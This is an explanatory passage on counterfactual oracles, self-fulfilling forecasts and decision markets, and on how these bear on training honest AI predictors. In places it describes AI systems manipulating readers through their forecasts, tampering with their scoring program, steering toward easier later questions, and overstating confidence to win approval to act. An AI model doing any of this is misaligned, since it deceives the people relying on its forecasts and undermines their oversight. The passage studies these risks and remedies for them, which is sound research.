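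Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one draw. If the operator groups the 10,000 questions into 200 batches of 50, the expected number of examples is still 100, but they come from only about two batches on average. There is also a 13% chance that no batch is erased and the system learns nothing.

The operator can't safely recover a lost answer by asking again. If people put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, the first oracle may anticipate this and base its forecast on a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. In a forum post about oracles, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask again anyway, perhaps by rewording the question. The temptation would be strongest in an emergency, when losing the answer would do the most harm.

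Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment then makes high-risk patients look safer in the records. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) similarly propose updating a score with data from a group of people whose care it does not guide. They prove that, for a population of N people, the total cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). At that rate, a population 1,000 times larger has about 100 times the total cost, so the cost per person falls by nine-tenths. But the people in the holdout group bear much of that cost, since they miss any treatment the score would have recommended.

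*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the model it uses for planning, so no real answers are lost. But without real erasures, nobody gets direct evidence of whether the model is right about what happens when an answer goes unread.

### Forecasts for a world where nobody read them

Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. The forecast assumes that nobody reads it, and anyone who reads it knows that this assumption is false.

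Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows the resulting error. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the published forecast. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts, but not when people did. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once published. The error in published forecasts was always 30% of the profit without a forecast, so it was largest for the most profitable companies.

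A warning should often predict what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acts on them. A city that asks about flooding, for example, needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. This kind of forecast is less useful to someone deciding whether to leave money in a bank, because that person needs to know what other readers of the forecast will do.

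Recent proposals are meant to forecast the world in which people do read the answer. Heitzig's system reports a range instead of one number, using a rule that leaves it no choice among self-consistent forecasts. If readers respond to a range no more extremely than they would to the numbers within it, the range runs from the unread forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating would reach. For the bank, that is 10% to 20%. But the range can change abruptly when the unread forecast crosses the tipping point of 60%. An unread forecast of 59% gives a range of 10% to 59%, and one of 61% gives 61% to 90%.

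Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) separate prediction from publication in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. It can estimate what would happen if each possible forecast were published. If several forecasts are self-consistent, a separate program chooses among them by explicit rules and may favor the safer one. For the bank, it could choose 10% over 90%. This still steers the outcome, but people can audit the rules and object to them.

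A user could also ask an AI to assume that its answer will be deleted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, any probability could seem valid. It suggests having a second copy of the AI judge whether revealing the answer would do harm.

### Several oracles at once

Withholding one forecast does little if people can read another. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if its own forecast is withheld but the other's is published. Both can then give the same self-fulfilling forecast, even though neither gains from influencing its own readers.

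The bank example shows how this could happen. Suppose two oracles each have a 1% erasure rate, with independent draws, and readers who see only one forecast respond to it as before. When the first oracle's answer disappears, people still see the second one's 99% of the time. If both oracles give the same answer p, it has to satisfy

p = 0.99 × f(p) + 0.01 × 0.20.

Solutions near 10% and 88% are both stable, so the oracles could settle on a forecast that causes a panic. In this example, raising the erasure rate above about 4% eliminates the high solution, because the oracles then learn often enough from times when nobody sees either forecast. More oracles would require a higher rate, since all their forecasts have to be withheld at once.

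Using one shared random draw to erase all forecasts together would solve the problem at any erasure rate. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* notes that competing companies might not manage the coordination this requires. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers having people commit to ignore a prediction whenever a true random number generator tells them to. It is generally pessimistic about this approach, partly because people might still read answers from other predictive models.

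### What the system actually learns

The reward formula determines which answer is best, but a trained system may not have learned to pursue that reward. The *Counterfactual Oracles* post explains that erasing answers amounts to choosing training examples at random after the system has responded. If the system can't predict which answers will be erased, the scored questions are a fair sample of all the questions it faces. This is an advantage over training only on historical records, whose questions may differ from current ones.

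A fair sample can still miss rare failures. If a system misbehaves on one question in 10,000, a sample with a 1% erasure rate will include the failure about once per million questions. Two systems can also behave identically in training even though one is trying to predict the outcome and the other is trying to get a high score by any means. The second will tamper with the scoring program if it gets the chance.

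A system might also care about its score on later questions and use the answers people do read to bring about easier ones. Some commenters on the post reply that common training methods optimize each question separately, which should discourage this. Others doubt that this holds when one answer can affect the next question. Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting may have an advantage because it is simpler, since a system that plans to influence its readers has to estimate the probabilities and then do further calculations. They don't know how to ensure that training produces an honest system.

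### When a forecast guides the choice it is about

In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each available option, and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. The other options never happen, so nobody can check the forecasts about them. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how this can reward lying.

In one example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes A's chance is 70% can earn money only by improving the forecast for A. But if the expert is honest, the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A. The expert does better by pretending that B's chance is below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

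Chen and colleagues solve this by having the manager choose partly at random and divide each payment by the probability of the choice. If the manager hires developer a with probability d(a), and s(a) is the expected payment for a forecast about that developer under an ordinary proper scoring rule, the expert's average payment from it is

d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = s(a).

The probability cancels, so the expert gains nothing by changing whom the manager hires. Randomly discarding police data relies on a similar cancellation.

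They also prove that an honest forecast can't be an expert's single best report unless every option has some chance of being chosen. If there is no chance that the manager will hire A, two experts who disagree only about A have the same expected payment for any given report, so no payment rule can make both of them strictly prefer to report honestly.

The next table shows the calculations for the example, with a payment of $1,000 for each unit by which a forecast reduces the squared error. The expert raises A's forecast from 60% to 70% and leaves B's at 80%.

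| Chance of hiring A | Expert's payment if A is hired and on time | If A is hired and late | Expert's average gain | Chance the project is on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $700 | −$1,300 | $10 | 79% |
| 1% | $7,000 | −$13,000 | $10 | 79.9% |
| 0.1% | $70,000 | −$130,000 | $10 | 79.99% |

Honesty about A is worth $10 on average in every row. Claiming that B has only a 65% chance would cost the expert $22.50 on average. But the payments become very large as the manager's choice becomes less random. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as an option's chance of being chosen approaches zero. With a fixed budget, each option's minimum chance of being chosen is its largest possible payment, before weighting, divided by the budget. If that payment is $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, the minimum is 2%.

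When a manager is choosing between two good developers, occasionally hiring the slower one does little harm. The harm grows with the number of options. If there are 50 candidates and each must have at least a 1% chance of being hired, the manager can hire the best one only 51% of the time. If the best has an 80% chance of finishing on time and the others average 40%, the overall chance of finishing on time falls to about 60%.

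Chen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem. A manager who has just learned that B is better has good reason to ignore a draw that picks A, and experts who expect this have no incentive to be honest. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people may not know the exact probabilities behind their own choices, and that training an AI this way takes more data as the smallest probability shrinks.

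### Honest forecasts without a lottery

Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete instead. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If one of them manipulates the decision maker into choosing a more predictable option, the task becomes easier for its rivals too, so the manipulator gains nothing. The decision maker can then always take the best option. When Hudson tested this training in a toy environment, it improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that models had already learned. The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

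*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes that experts forecast an indicator of how well each option would do, one that people can observe whichever option they choose. This also removes the need for a lottery, but only if such an indicator exists. A poor indicator would bring back the usual problems of optimizing a proxy.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) applies the decision-market results to AI agents that report how confident they are before getting permission to act. The agent's report is scored for accuracy, but it also affects whether the agent can act and earn its reward for the task, so an agent may gain by overstating its confidence. Under Chen and colleagues' solution, people would sometimes have to approve an action at random even when the agent reported that it would probably fail. That might be acceptable for a spelling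 correction, but not for deleting a company's database.
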